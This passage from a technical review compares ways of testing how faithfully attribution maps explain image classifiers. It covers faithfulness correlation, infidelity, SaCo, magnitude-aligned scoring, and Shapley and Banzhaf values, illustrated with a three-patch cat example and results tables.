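The cat example suggests why. If we pool all six removals in the table above, the scores 3, 3 and 2 have a correlation of 0.71, and a map that gives every patch the same score reaches 0.67. Removing more patches usually lowers the model score further, and a sum of positive scores also grows with the number of patches, so differences in set size raise the correlation for any map with positive scores. The occlusion map, which gives both ears 0, has a pooled correlation of exactly 0.

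The same effect probably explains why Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and RISE all had correlations between −0.67 and −0.69 when Covert and colleagues used them to explain classes that were not in the picture. Removing evidence for the true class tends to raise the probabilities of the other classes, so a map with positive scores predicts a fall in probability where there is a rise.

Fixing the set size avoids this problem, but the correlation still only partly tests the size of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. So does adding 100 to every score, because each sum then grows by the same amount. The correlation measures whether differences between scores are in proportion to differences between drops, but not whether a score of 3 corresponds to a drop of 3.

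Faithfulness correlation is still used for image classifiers. Mehrotra and colleagues report it alongside ROAD and find that H-Sets beats five other methods on every dataset and network they tried. They correlate the drop with the average score of the removed features rather than the sum, which gives the same correlation if all sets are the same size.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. Let I be a random change to the picture x, and let φ_i be the importance of pixel i per unit of change. The infidelity of the map is

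E_I [ ( Σ_i I_i φ_i − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

and lower values are better. If the change moves the pixels of a random set S to their replacement values and leaves the others alone, then the score a_i is φ_i times the change in pixel i, and the formula becomes

E_S [ ( Σ_{i∈S} a_i − ( v(N) − v(N \ S) ) )² ]

The experimenter chooses how to sample the perturbation I, which determines both the contexts tested and the map with the lowest possible infidelity. Yeh and colleagues suggest moving all pixels to a baseline, moving only some of them, adding noise to the baseline or drawing from several baselines. They preferred squared error partly because it is easier to optimise than a correlation.

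Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe such tests by three choices: which altered inputs to compare, how to assess each comparison and how to combine the assessments. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation can use the same altered inputs, but they combine the results differently, and this matters for the cat. These are the average squared errors:

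| Scores for A, B, C | One patch removed | Two patches removed | All six removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The first map has the same error for both set sizes, although its correlation changes from −1 to +1. The ranking of the maps still reverses, because occlusion has the lower error when one patch is missing and the higher error when two are.

The lowest error that any scores can reach over all six removals is 2.4, with 1.8 for each ear and 0.8 for the fur. The fur's score is less than half of the 2 that the fur adds in every context, because it has to offset errors that the ears cause. A low infidelity therefore doesn't guarantee that each score is right.

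Unlike a correlation, infidelity depends on the scale of the map. Multiplying the scores 3, 3 and 2 by ten raises the error from 6 to 1,608. This dependence is reasonable if the scores are meant to be in the units of the model score, as they are for integrated gradients. Grad-CAM scores are not meant to be in those units, so their infidelity may reflect an arbitrary scale more than a bad explanation.

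Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity by removing random squares from pictures. The methods in this table multiply their scores by the difference between the picture and the baseline:

| Method | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Shapley values | 1.20 | 5.78 | not tested |
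| Map optimised for square removal | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The last method wins because it minimises the quantity that the test measures, as Yeh and colleagues point out.

To test whether infidelity matters to people, researchers trained two networks on pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the animal and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at maps and guessed which half the network used. Their guesses were right 47% of the time with gradient maps (infidelity 0.55), 50% with SmoothGrad (0.38), 53% with integrated gradients (0.35) and 88% with a map optimised for low infidelity (0.00). Accuracy rose as infidelity fell, but the first three results are close to guessing, and the researchers had optimised the fourth map for removing the left or right half of the picture, which was the distinction people had to judge.

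*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) compares several metrics' scores with how useful attribution maps were to people in practice. μFidelity, a form of faithfulness correlation, predicted usefulness poorly and no better than deletion did. A map can be faithful without helping anyone, so this result is evidence against using μFidelity as a proxy for usefulness, not against using it to measure faithfulness.

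### Why random pixels make a weak test

Yeh and colleagues removed squares because they considered removing random pixels "somewhat meaningless", since the surrounding pixels preserve nearly all the information. Song and colleagues' results with retrained networks fit this explanation.

Removing individual pixels at random also causes a statistical problem, because almost every set takes away nearly the same share of the object. Suppose an object covers a fifth of a 224 × 224 picture and we remove 5,000 pixels. About 1,000 of them will belong to the object, with a standard deviation of only 27, so the correlation depends on tiny differences between sets. If we instead remove 20 of 196 patches at random, about 4 will belong to the object, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Some sets then remove twice as much of the object as others, so the correlation is based on much larger differences.

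*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) changes the default settings of Quantus, a software package for evaluating explanations. The paper's version of faithfulness correlation removes patches instead of random pixels, to match the scale of object parts.

Larger patches do not solve the problem of unfamiliar replacement values. In a controlled experiment in *AttributionLab* (2023), sensitivity-n, insertion and deletion all became unreliable when the network had not been trained to handle the replacement values. A test that compares exact sizes may be especially vulnerable, because an artificial drop affects the calculation directly even if the order of the drops stays the same.

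### Comparing groups of pixels in pairs

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, object that ranking tests never measure the least relevant pixels on their own. By the time a deletion run reaches the sky behind an elephant, the elephant has gone. Their alternative, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), removes each group of pixels from the complete picture:

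1. sort the pixels by score and divide them into K groups of equal size, usually ten;
2. add up the scores in each group to get s(G);
3. replace one group at a time with the picture's mean value, restoring the others, and record the drop in the probability of the predicted class;
4. for each pair of groups, take the difference between their sums, and count it as positive if the group with the higher sum caused at least as large a drop, and as negative otherwise.

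With w_ij for the signed difference between groups i and j, the coefficient is

F = Σ_{i<j} w_ij / Σ_{i<j} |w_ij|

which lies between −1 and 1. A random map should score about 0, because its groups have similar effects and each comparison is as likely to come out one way as the other.

Wu and colleagues compared SaCo with AOPC on a photograph of a linnet, using two attention-based maps and a random one. Removing each map's top 30% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by more than 0.9, so all three maps had a high AOPC, but the random map's SaCo was near 0. Across three datasets and three vision transformers, random maps also scored near 0 on SaCo, although they sometimes beat established methods on the ranking tests.

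SaCo's rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of four ranking tests, which correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo captures an aspect of faithfulness that the others miss. The difference in contexts could also produce such low correlations, since every SaCo measurement with ten groups leaves nine tenths of the picture visible, which can make redundant evidence look unimportant. If each patch of the cat forms its own group, the scores 3, 3 and 2 get an F of −1 and the occlusion map gets +1, just as with sensitivity-1.

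The number of groups matters as well. These are some of the results on ImageNet, averaged over the three transformers:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |

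The first three methods were designed for transformers. Increasing the number of groups from five to twenty moves ATTCAT from sixth of ten methods to second, almost tied with Transformer-MM.

SaCo also uses less information about size than its description suggests. It measures how far apart two scores are, but it considers only which of the two drops is larger, not by how much. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 get a perfect F of 1 whenever the drops come in the same order, and so do scores of 3, 2 and 1. The sizes of the scores affect the result only when some pair is in the wrong order, where they determine how heavily that mistake counts. Wu and colleagues state that a larger gap in scores should go with a larger gap in effects, but the formula does not check this.

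In *Explaining RhythmFormer*, Chen and Nordling (2026) adapted SaCo to a network that estimates a person's pulse from video of the face. They replaced the drop in class probability with the average absolute change in the predicted pulse wave, so a change in either direction counts as importance. The best of their four methods reached an F of 0.92.

### Adding score sizes to a ranking test

A map can lose its contrast while its scores stay in the same order. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) added the same constant to every score of a map, which made unimportant pixels look fairly important but did not change the insertion and deletion results. Faithfulness correlation at a fixed set size and SaCo would also stay the same, since both depend only on differences between scores.

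Their Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) keeps the insertion and deletion procedure but adds a second curve. After k steps of insertion, the model response MR_k is the class probability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without ever falling. The density response DR_k is the share of the map's total absolute score that belongs to the pixels inserted so far. The gap between the curves is a penalty:

MAS insertion = average of MR_k − average of |MR_k − DR_k|

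For deletion, the density response falls from 1 to 0, and the penalty is added because lower values are better. A map does well at insertion if the first pixels inserted restore most of the class probability and also hold most of the total score.

On a picture of a warplane, the average model response was 0.992 for a noisy map from a variant of integrated gradients and 0.975 for a map from guided backpropagation, so ordinary insertion ranks the noisy map higher. MAS reverses the order because it subtracts a penalty of 0.183 from the noisy map's score and only 0.067 from the guided backpropagation map's, leaving 0.809 and 0.908.

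Walker and colleagues then measured how consistently each test ranked three maps over 5,000 pictures, where 1 means the same ranking every time. They also checked how well the rankings agreed when they replaced the standard replacement with random values. For ResNet-101 on ImageNet, the results were:

| Test | Consistency across pictures | Agreement after changing the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.479 | 0.495 |
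| Deletion | 0.378 | 0.369 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.657 | 0.600 |
| MAS insertion | 0.634 | 0.554 |
| MAS deletion | 0.678 | 0.680 |
| MAS insertion minus MAS deletion | 0.715 | 0.660 |

Subtracting the ordinary deletion score from the ordinary insertion score achieves much of the improvement on this network, but MAS had a clearer lead on a vision transformer, with a consistency of 0.650 against 0.448.

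Consistent rankings are weak evidence that a test is right. The density response depends on the network only through the map, so a penalty for spread-out scores can produce stable rankings even if it has little to do with what the network uses. Walker and colleagues chose maps that differed visibly in noise, and MAS consistently gave the best score to guided backpropagation, the sharpest of the three for ResNet-101. That method's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network, although it did well in Binder and colleagues' blurring test.

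MAS still measures each patch in only one context per run. The cat's two ears are interchangeable, but the best map for insertion gives one ear 6, the fur 2 and the other ear 0. Its two curves coincide, so the penalty is zero. In deletion, the same map gets a large penalty, because removing the first ear leaves the model score at 8 when the map implies a drop of 6.

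## Judging scores by their average effect over all coalitions

One ear of the three-patch cat adds 6 to the model score if the other ear is hidden and nothing if it is visible, so a test that uses a single context can give either number. Coalition-averaged measures take the mean effect over all contexts. The best known is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. For an image classifier, the members are the patches and the earnings are the model score.

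### The Shapley value

Suppose we uncover the patches one at a time in random order and write down how much each adds to the score as it appears. A patch's Shapley value is the average of that number over all possible orders. With two ears (A and B) and some fur (C), there are six:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 2 |
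| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Many orders put the same patches before patch i, so we can also write the average as a sum over contexts T:

φ_i = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i}} |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in T come before i. The shares of all contexts of a given size add up to 1/n, so every size counts equally. In a picture with 196 patches, the empty context has as much weight as all of the about 3 × 10^57 contexts of 97 patches put together.

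The usual argument for this formula is that no other has all four of these properties, or axioms:

- efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is the completeness property of integrated gradients;
- symmetry: two patches with the same marginal effect in every context get the same score;
- dummy: a patch with no effect in any context gets 0;
- linearity: if the model score is a sum of two other scores, each patch's value is the sum of its values for those two.

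*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this by starting from a very simple kind of value function, which is 1 when all the patches of some set T are visible and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives 0 to every patch outside T, and symmetry and efficiency split the 1 equally among those inside. Any value function is a weighted sum of such simple ones (plus the constant v(∅)), and the weights are the interactions d(T). Linearity then settles everything else:

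φ_i = Σ_{T ∋ i} d(T) / |T|

For ear A this gives 6 − 6/2 = 3. The Shapley value thus divides each interaction equally among the patches that take part in it.

This proof relies heavily on linearity, the hardest of the four axioms to defend. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Linearity makes sense for an ensemble that averages the outputs of two networks, but it is less clear why it should restrict how we explain a single network.

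### Other weights for the contexts

If we keep the other axioms but drop efficiency, we get a family of averages called semivalues. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) describes each semivalue by a probability distribution over a number t between 0 and 1. To compute a patch's semivalue, we draw t from this distribution, reveal each of the other patches with probability t, and measure the patch's marginal effect. Averaging this effect over many draws gives the semivalue.

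For the Shapley value, all values of t are equally likely. For the Banzhaf value, t is always 1/2, so every context has the same weight. Beta Shapley values draw t from a beta distribution with two parameters, α and β. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), a context of s patches then has the weight

B(s + β, n − s − 1 + α) / B(α, β)

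where B is the beta function. A larger α favours small contexts and a larger β favours large ones. At the extreme, t is always 1 and only the full context counts. This is occlusion of a single patch, which Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, treat as the simplest measure of a contribution. For the cat, the choice matters a great deal:

| Average | Weight with 0 others visible | 1 other | 2 others | Each ear | Fur |
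|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Shapley | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 | 2 |
| Beta Shapley (1, 4) | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An ear's score is 6 times the average probability that the other ear is hidden. The ears rank above the fur when the average t is below 2/3, and below the fur when it is higher. Giving up efficiency frees the choice of weights, which in this table can reverse the ranking. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* mentions a common view that efficiency is redundant when only the ranking matters, because it merely normalises the scores. Rescaling does preserve a ranking, but that view leaves out the effect of the weights. Naudot and colleagues describe the weights as an assumption about which coalitions are likely or relevant. For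 an image classifier, no obvious fact determines which coalitions those are.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree on the cat only because its largest interaction involves two patches. If a score of 6 requires three patches together, each has a Shapley value of 2 but a Banzhaf value of 1.5, since the other two are both visible in only a quarter of the contexts. The gap can be much larger with many features. In the object of 100 pixels whose score jumps from 0 to 10 once any 50 are visible, each pixel has a Shapley value of 0.1 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.8, so the Shapley values add up to 10 and the Banzhaf values to about 80.

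However, the Banzhaf value is more consistent than the Shapley value when we merge two patches. If we merge two of the three interdependent patches, the new patch's Banzhaf value is 3, the sum of the two original values, whereas its Shapley value differs from the corresponding sum. This advantage holds only for pairs. Merging all three patches gives a Banzhaf value of 6, although their separate values sum to 4.5.

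In a picture of 196 patches, the Banzhaf value depends almost entirely on contexts in which about half the patches are visible, because about 95% of all contexts contain between 84 and 111 patches. The Shapley value gives those contexts only 14% of its weight. It gives about a fifth to contexts with less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the patches, which have practically no weight in the Banzhaf value. Deng and colleagues found the strongest interactions in these nearly empty and nearly complete contexts.

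### Fitting a sum to the model's scores

Infidelity and its relatives treat the scores in a map as predictions of what happens when patches disappear. We can also turn this around and look for the scores that predict best. Let

g(S) = β_0 + Σ_{i ∈ S} β_i

be a starting value plus a fixed amount for each visible patch, and choose the numbers that minimise

Σ_S w(S) · [v(S) − g(S)]²

If all coalitions have the same weight w(S), the best β_i are the Banzhaf values. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves this and credits Hammer and Holzman (1992) with an earlier proof for a special case. Across all coalitions, each patch's visibility is independent of the others', so β_i is the average score with patch i visible minus the average score with it hidden. For ear A, these averages are 7 and 4, so β_i is 3.

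The Shapley values come out if we instead force g to be exact for the empty and the full picture and weight the remaining coalitions by the Shapley kernel:

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) traces this result to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988. The kernel is infinite for the empty and full pictures, and Sarpong and Commey explain that this is why the method treats those two as fixed constraints. Among the other coalitions, the smallest and largest get the highest weights. With 196 patches, the total weight of the single-patch coalitions is 49 times that of the 98-patch coalitions.

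So an experimenter who picks the subsets, weights and fixed points of an infidelity test also determines which map wins, perhaps without noticing. For three patches, the Shapley kernel gives all six partly visible pictures the same weight. The scores 3, 3 and 2 have an average squared error of 6 over those pictures, the lowest possible for scores that add up to 8. The scores 1.8, 1.8 and 0.8 reduce the error to 2.4, but only because they add up to 4.4. They are not an average of marginal effects under any weighting, since the fur adds 2 in every context and its average effect must therefore be 2, not 0.8.

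### Testing other maps against Shapley values

In a ranking test, the map being tested determines the contexts, so different maps are scored on somewhat different measurements. Shapley values depend on the model, the picture and the replacement, but not on any map, so we can estimate them once and compare every map with the same values.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, do this for individual pixels, with Shapley values in the role of the correct scores. Their test has five steps:

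1. compute an attribution map with scores a_i;
2. select a group G of pixels, namely the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the highest scores, or with the lowest;
3. estimate the Shapley values φ̂_i by random sampling, with the average pixel value as the replacement;
4. divide both maps by their norms (the square root of the sum of squared scores), so that their scales do not matter;
5. compare the averages of the two maps over the group.

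The resulting measure of bias, averaged over pictures, is

(1/|G|) · | Σ_{i∈G} φ̂_i / ‖φ̂‖ − Σ_{i∈G} a_i / ‖a‖ |

and lower is better. They use groups because the estimates for single pixels are very noisy. With m random draws, the variance of one pixel's estimate is σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of its marginal effect. The variance of the group's average is σ²/(m|G|), provided that the errors of different pixels are independent and about equally large. The top 10% of a 224 × 224 picture is 5,018 pixels, so 100 draws would fix the group's average as precisely as 500,000 draws would fix a single pixel.

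Zhang and colleagues made 1,000 draws for each picture from CIFAR-10 and 100 for each object they cropped from Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of photographs. These are some of the Pascal VOC results, multiplied by 1,000:

| Method | VGG-16, top 10% | VGG-16, bottom 10% | ResNet-50, top 10% | ResNet-50, bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 7.64 | 8.69 | 7.66 | 8.31 |
| Gradient × input | 6.56 | 7.68 | 7.28 | 8.24 |
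| Guided backpropagation | 5.63 | 8.65 | 6.33 | 8.50 |
| DeepSHAP | 7.68 | 3.96 | 7.38 | 8.39 |
| LIME | 8.64 | 5.80 | 8.76 | 4.30 |
| LRP | 4.61 | 2.88 | not tested | not tested |

They conclude that LRP is the least biased method on VGG, AlexNet and the small network LeNet, and that gradient × input and guided backpropagation are the least biased on ResNets. The first conclusion fits the VGG columns well, but the second needs a qualification because LIME has about half the bias of either method in the last column. They say LIME is volatile because it gives one score to a whole segment of the picture.

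DeepSHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, so Zhang and colleagues take LRP's better score as a sign that the test does not favour Shapley-based methods. That inference is weak, because DeepSHAP can approximate Shapley values poorly. It applies the Shapley value layer by layer, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs that are all 1, and the baseline is 0. Each input has a Shapley value of 1/3. The layered version gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it starts with the last two. A method that sampled Shapley values directly, with the same replacement and enough draws, would get a bias near zero by construction.

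If the pictures had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, a map of pure Gaussian noise would have a bias of roughly 7.8 for its top 10%, in the units of the table. The gradient maps hardly improve on that, at 7.64 and 7.66. Either these maps carry almost no information about the Shapley values, or the estimated values are mostly noise, which would make the numbers in the table unreliable. The second is quite possible with 100 draws. Grouping lets errors cancel in the sum over the group, but not in the norm ‖φ̂‖, which adds up squares. A noisy estimate therefore has too large a norm, and dividing by it shrinks the Shapley side of the comparison towards zero.

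The test also ignores how scores are assigned within a group, so swapping the scores of any two pixels in the top 10% leaves that group's result unchanged. And it requires maps with both positive and negative scores, which rules out methods that produce only a positive mask.

The same paper includes a robustness test that is hard to reconcile with its use of Shapley values. The test hides half of the picture, recomputes the map and penalizes the method for any change in the scores of the visible half. But if we hide one of the cat's ears, the Shapley value of the other rises from 3 to 6, as it should. Exact Shapley values would have a non-robustness of 0.64 in this example, compared with 0.24 for guided backpropagation on VGG-16. Low non-robustness may therefore just mean that a method ignores context.

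### The cost of an estimate

A 224 × 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, and the number of its coalitions has more than 15,000 digits, which is too many to run the network on each one. The simplest alternative is to sample random orders of the features. Each order of n features takes n + 1 runs of the network and yields one marginal effect per feature. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. An ear of the cat adds either 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 3, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.3 after 100 orders and 0.03 after 10,000.

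Shapley values are much harder to estimate for single pixels. If the probability of the class rises from 0 to 1 over the whole picture, the average pixel has a Shapley value of 0.00002. If a pixel's marginal effect varies with a standard deviation of 0.001, just reducing the standard error to the size of the average score would take 2,500 orders, or about 125 million runs.

Most studies therefore work with patches or segments, which still take a lot of computation. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divides a photograph of a brown bear into 247 regions and draws 50,000 samples to estimate a matrix whose rows add up to the Shapley values. A thousand samples took about an hour, so at that rate the photograph took about two days.

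KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, samples coalitions instead of orders and solves the least-squares problem with the Shapley kernel. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) could not prove that its estimates are unbiased, so they built a version whose estimates provably are. In an experiment on census data, the original was the better choice because its bias was negligible and its variance clearly lower. They also recommend drawing each coalition together with its complement, so that every patch is visible in exactly one picture of each pair, which reduces sampling noise. The variance of their unbiased version falls in proportion to 1/m for m samples, and they use this to estimate the uncertainty of the scores and decide when to stop sampling.

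For vision transformers with 196 patches, Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge. This is why they trained ViT Shapley, which predicts all the values in one run. The training uses no correct Shapley values. It minimises the squared error of the additive fit, with coalitions drawn according to the Shapley kernel, and they prove that

average distance from the Shapley values ≤ √( 2 H_{n−1} (L − L*) )

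Here L is the error that the trained network reaches, L* is the error that the exact Shapley values would leave, and H_{n−1} = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is about 5.9 for 196 patches. L* is zero only if the model is additive. For the cat it is 6. If we knew this, an error of 7 would mean that the predicted scores were at most √3, or about 1.7, away from the exact Shapley values. For a photograph we do not know L*, so the bound justifies the training method but does not by itself give a margin of error. The values may also describe a fine-tuned copy of the classifier instead of the original, because a classifier that was not trained on images with missing patches first needs fine-tuning to handle them.

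In *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023) train their estimator, SimSHAP, directly on noisy sampled Shapley values. This can work because a network that minimises squared error learns the average of its targets, so unbiased noise averages out over many examples. They report accuracy comparable to sampling in a small fraction of the time.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) approaches single-pixel detail with only 100 to 1,000 model runs. It merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into larger and larger regions until they form a tree covering the whole picture, then works down from the top, splitting the regions with the highest scores. When a region splits in two, each half's score is the average of its effect with the other half visible and its effect with the other half hidden. The method needs few runs because it leaves out most contexts,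 showing or hiding regions elsewhere in the tree only as a whole.

Rashid and colleagues call the results Shapley values, but strictly they are Owen values, a variant for grouped features, and they can change with how the tree groups the features. Suppose again that a score of 6 requires three patches together. If the tree joins the first two and adds the third at the top, the scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, although the patches play identical roles. Rashid and colleagues judge their maps by insertion and deletion areas and by overlap with the object's outline, none of which measures how far the maps are from exact Shapley values.

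For a single photograph, sampling can feasibly produce a converged estimate with about 200 patches, though the computation takes a long time. Maps that are finer or need less computation rely on approximations whose error is hard to check. This matters more when the values are used to evaluate other maps than when they are used as an explanation. If a map differs from the estimated values by less than the estimate's error, the difference is no reason to reject the map.

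### Many Shapley values for one picture

The axioms determine a unique formula for any given value function, but they don't specify which value function to use. Sundararajan and Najmi list several versions in the literature that handle missing features differently and give very different scores, which they think makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

They mainly criticize the version that fills gaps with content that fits the visible features. Imagine a network that responds only to a bird's beak, which adds 6 to the score, and an inpainting model that draws a suitable beak whenever the tail is visible. The score is then 6 when the beak, the tail or both are visible, so each gets a Shapley value of 3, although the network ignores the tail. No axiom fails, because the tail affects v. But anyone who reads the dummy axiom as a statement about the network would expect the tail to get 0.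 *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) also points out that the axioms assume a value function, and proposes new axioms that start from the model and the data.

Some researchers want the tail to get credit. Kumar and colleagues describe the case for this in audits, where the aim is to find proxies, which are features that stand in for something the model should not use. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) accepts both aims and suggests other replacements when users care more about how the model calculates its output. Faithfulness concerns that calculation, so a faithfulness metric should probably not credit the tail.

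With a fixed replacement such as a mean colour, the tail gets a score of 0, but the unfamiliar pictures this creates are a serious problem. A ranking test can limit this problem by stopping after 15% of the pixels are removed. This isn't possible with the Shapley value, because half of its weight falls on contexts in which less than half the picture is visible. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of replacement a catch-22.

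Fixing the baseline still leaves a choice of attribution method. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, under some technical conditions, the Shapley value with a baseline is the only method that satisfies five axioms: linearity, dummy, symmetry, one about rescaling the inputs, and one requiring a feature's score to rise with its value if the model's output does. If we replace the last axiom with proportionality, which requires inputs that matter only through their sum to share the credit in proportion to their size, the only method left is integrated gradients. Take a model that cubes the sum of two pixel values, 5 and 1, with a baseline of zero. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, and integrated gradients give 180 and 36. An evaluation that treats the Shapley values as correct would give integrated gradients an error of 10 on each pixel, even though a uniqueness theorem supports them too.

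The difference comes from the pictures each method uses. Integrated gradients gradually dims the whole picture, while the Shapley value mixes original pixels with black ones. If we want to know what happens when patches are removed, the Shapley value fits better, but this reason for preferring it doesn't come from the axioms.

### Whether an average answers the question

A patch's Shapley value also depends on how many patches carry the same evidence. If the cat's whiskers can replace either ear, the three interchangeable patches get 2 each, the same as the fur. With a fourth substitute, each gets 1.5 and ranks below the fur, although hiding all four would still lower the classifier's output by 6. Kumar and colleagues raise this problem for duplicated features in general, and it is hard to avoid in images because the experimenter chooses how to divide them into patches. An attribution map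 can therefore match the Shapley values for one grid of patches but not those for another.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that equal division explains much. In their example, a model multiplies all its inputs, each of which averages zero. Hiding any one input makes the expected output zero, so all inputs get equal shares, even if one is far larger than the rest. When a network needs several patches together, equal shares seem to fairly describe what happens if one is missing, but they don't show which patch would change the score most if we altered it slightly.

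An ear always adds either 0 or 6, so its Shapley value of 3 is not its effect in any context. The 6 is the number needed to judge whether one ear is enough for the network, and the 0 is the number needed to judge whether the network can do without it. Kumar and colleagues point out that each marginal effect is the answer to a question of this kind, and that people care about some of these questions much more than others. They borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, which is the only one of the three factors that is necessary. An average over all coalitions splits the credit among all three.

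Two papers from 2023, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* and *Explainability is NOT a Game*, go further and argue that the approach is flawed in principle. The first constructs functions for which exact Shapley values give credit to features that are irrelevant to the prediction and none to features that are relevant. The second attributes the problem to including coalitions that should not count. Both base relevance on the sets of features that are enough to guarantee a prediction, so their examples show that Shapley values do not measure this kind of relevance, but they do not show that Shapley values get the average effect wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues replace the average with the least core, which focuses on the coalition whose value most exceeds the total score the map gives its features.

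Testing other maps against Shapley values can make a map look wrong when it correctly measures something else. For example, a map that gives one ear 6, the other 0 and the fur 2 correctly describes one way to build up the cat's full score, but it differs from the Shapley values by 3 on each ear.

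## Why Shapley rankings and ranking tests disagree

A map of Shapley values ranks the patches of a picture, so we can run an insertion test on it as on any other map. It does not always get the best score, even though Shapley values take every context into account. In the three-patch cat, the ears (A and B) have Shapley values of 3 each and the fur (C) has 2, so the Shapley order is A, B, C, with an insertion sum of 20. The order A, C, B has a higher sum of 22. Hama and colleagues trace such differences to interactions, which the two measures count differently.

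### When an interaction starts to count

A coalition's score is v(∅) plus the interactions d(T) of all the sets of patches T inside it, single patches included. In an insertion test, an interaction therefore has no effect until the last of its patches appears, and from then on it contributes in full. Let last(T) be the step at which that happens. The scores after steps last(T), last(T) + 1 and so on up to n all include d(T), which makes n − last(T) + 1 of them. Adding up the scores after every step gives

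insertion = n · v(∅) + Σ_T (n − last(T) + 1) · d(T)

and this counting argument is the whole proof. For the cat, the formula gives the same sums as the test itself:

| Order | A alone (6) | B alone (6) | C alone (2) | A with B (−6) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 × 6 = 18 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × (−6) = −12 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 3 × 6 = 18 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × (−6) = −6 | 22 |
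| C, A, B | 2 × 6 = 12 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × (−6) = −6 | 18 |

Moving the second ear from second to third place loses 6 from its own effect but regains 6 by delaying the negative interaction, and moving the fur up adds 2. A good insertion order therefore puts features with large separate effects first, inserts all members of a positive interaction early, and delays at least one member of each negative interaction.

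The Shapley value splits the −6 equally between the ears, but in an insertion run all of it counts against the ear inserted second. That ear is then worth 0 and should come after the fur, even though its Shapley value is higher than the fur's.

This can happen even when the redundancy is only partial. Hama and colleagues give an example with three features whose separate effects are 3, 2 and 1, and a single interaction between the first two. If that interaction is −1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in Shapley order gives an insertion sum of 11, but swapping the last two raises it to 11.5. They note that no such example exists with only two features. They consider neither measure wrong and think each can be a reasonable proxy for the other.

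### Equal Shapley values, different best orders

A picture in which patches A, B and C add 3, 3 and 2 in every context has the same Shapley values as the cat picture. Its best insertion order, however, is A, B, C, with a sum of 17, compared with 16 for A, C, B. The Shapley values alone are therefore not enough to choose between the two orders.

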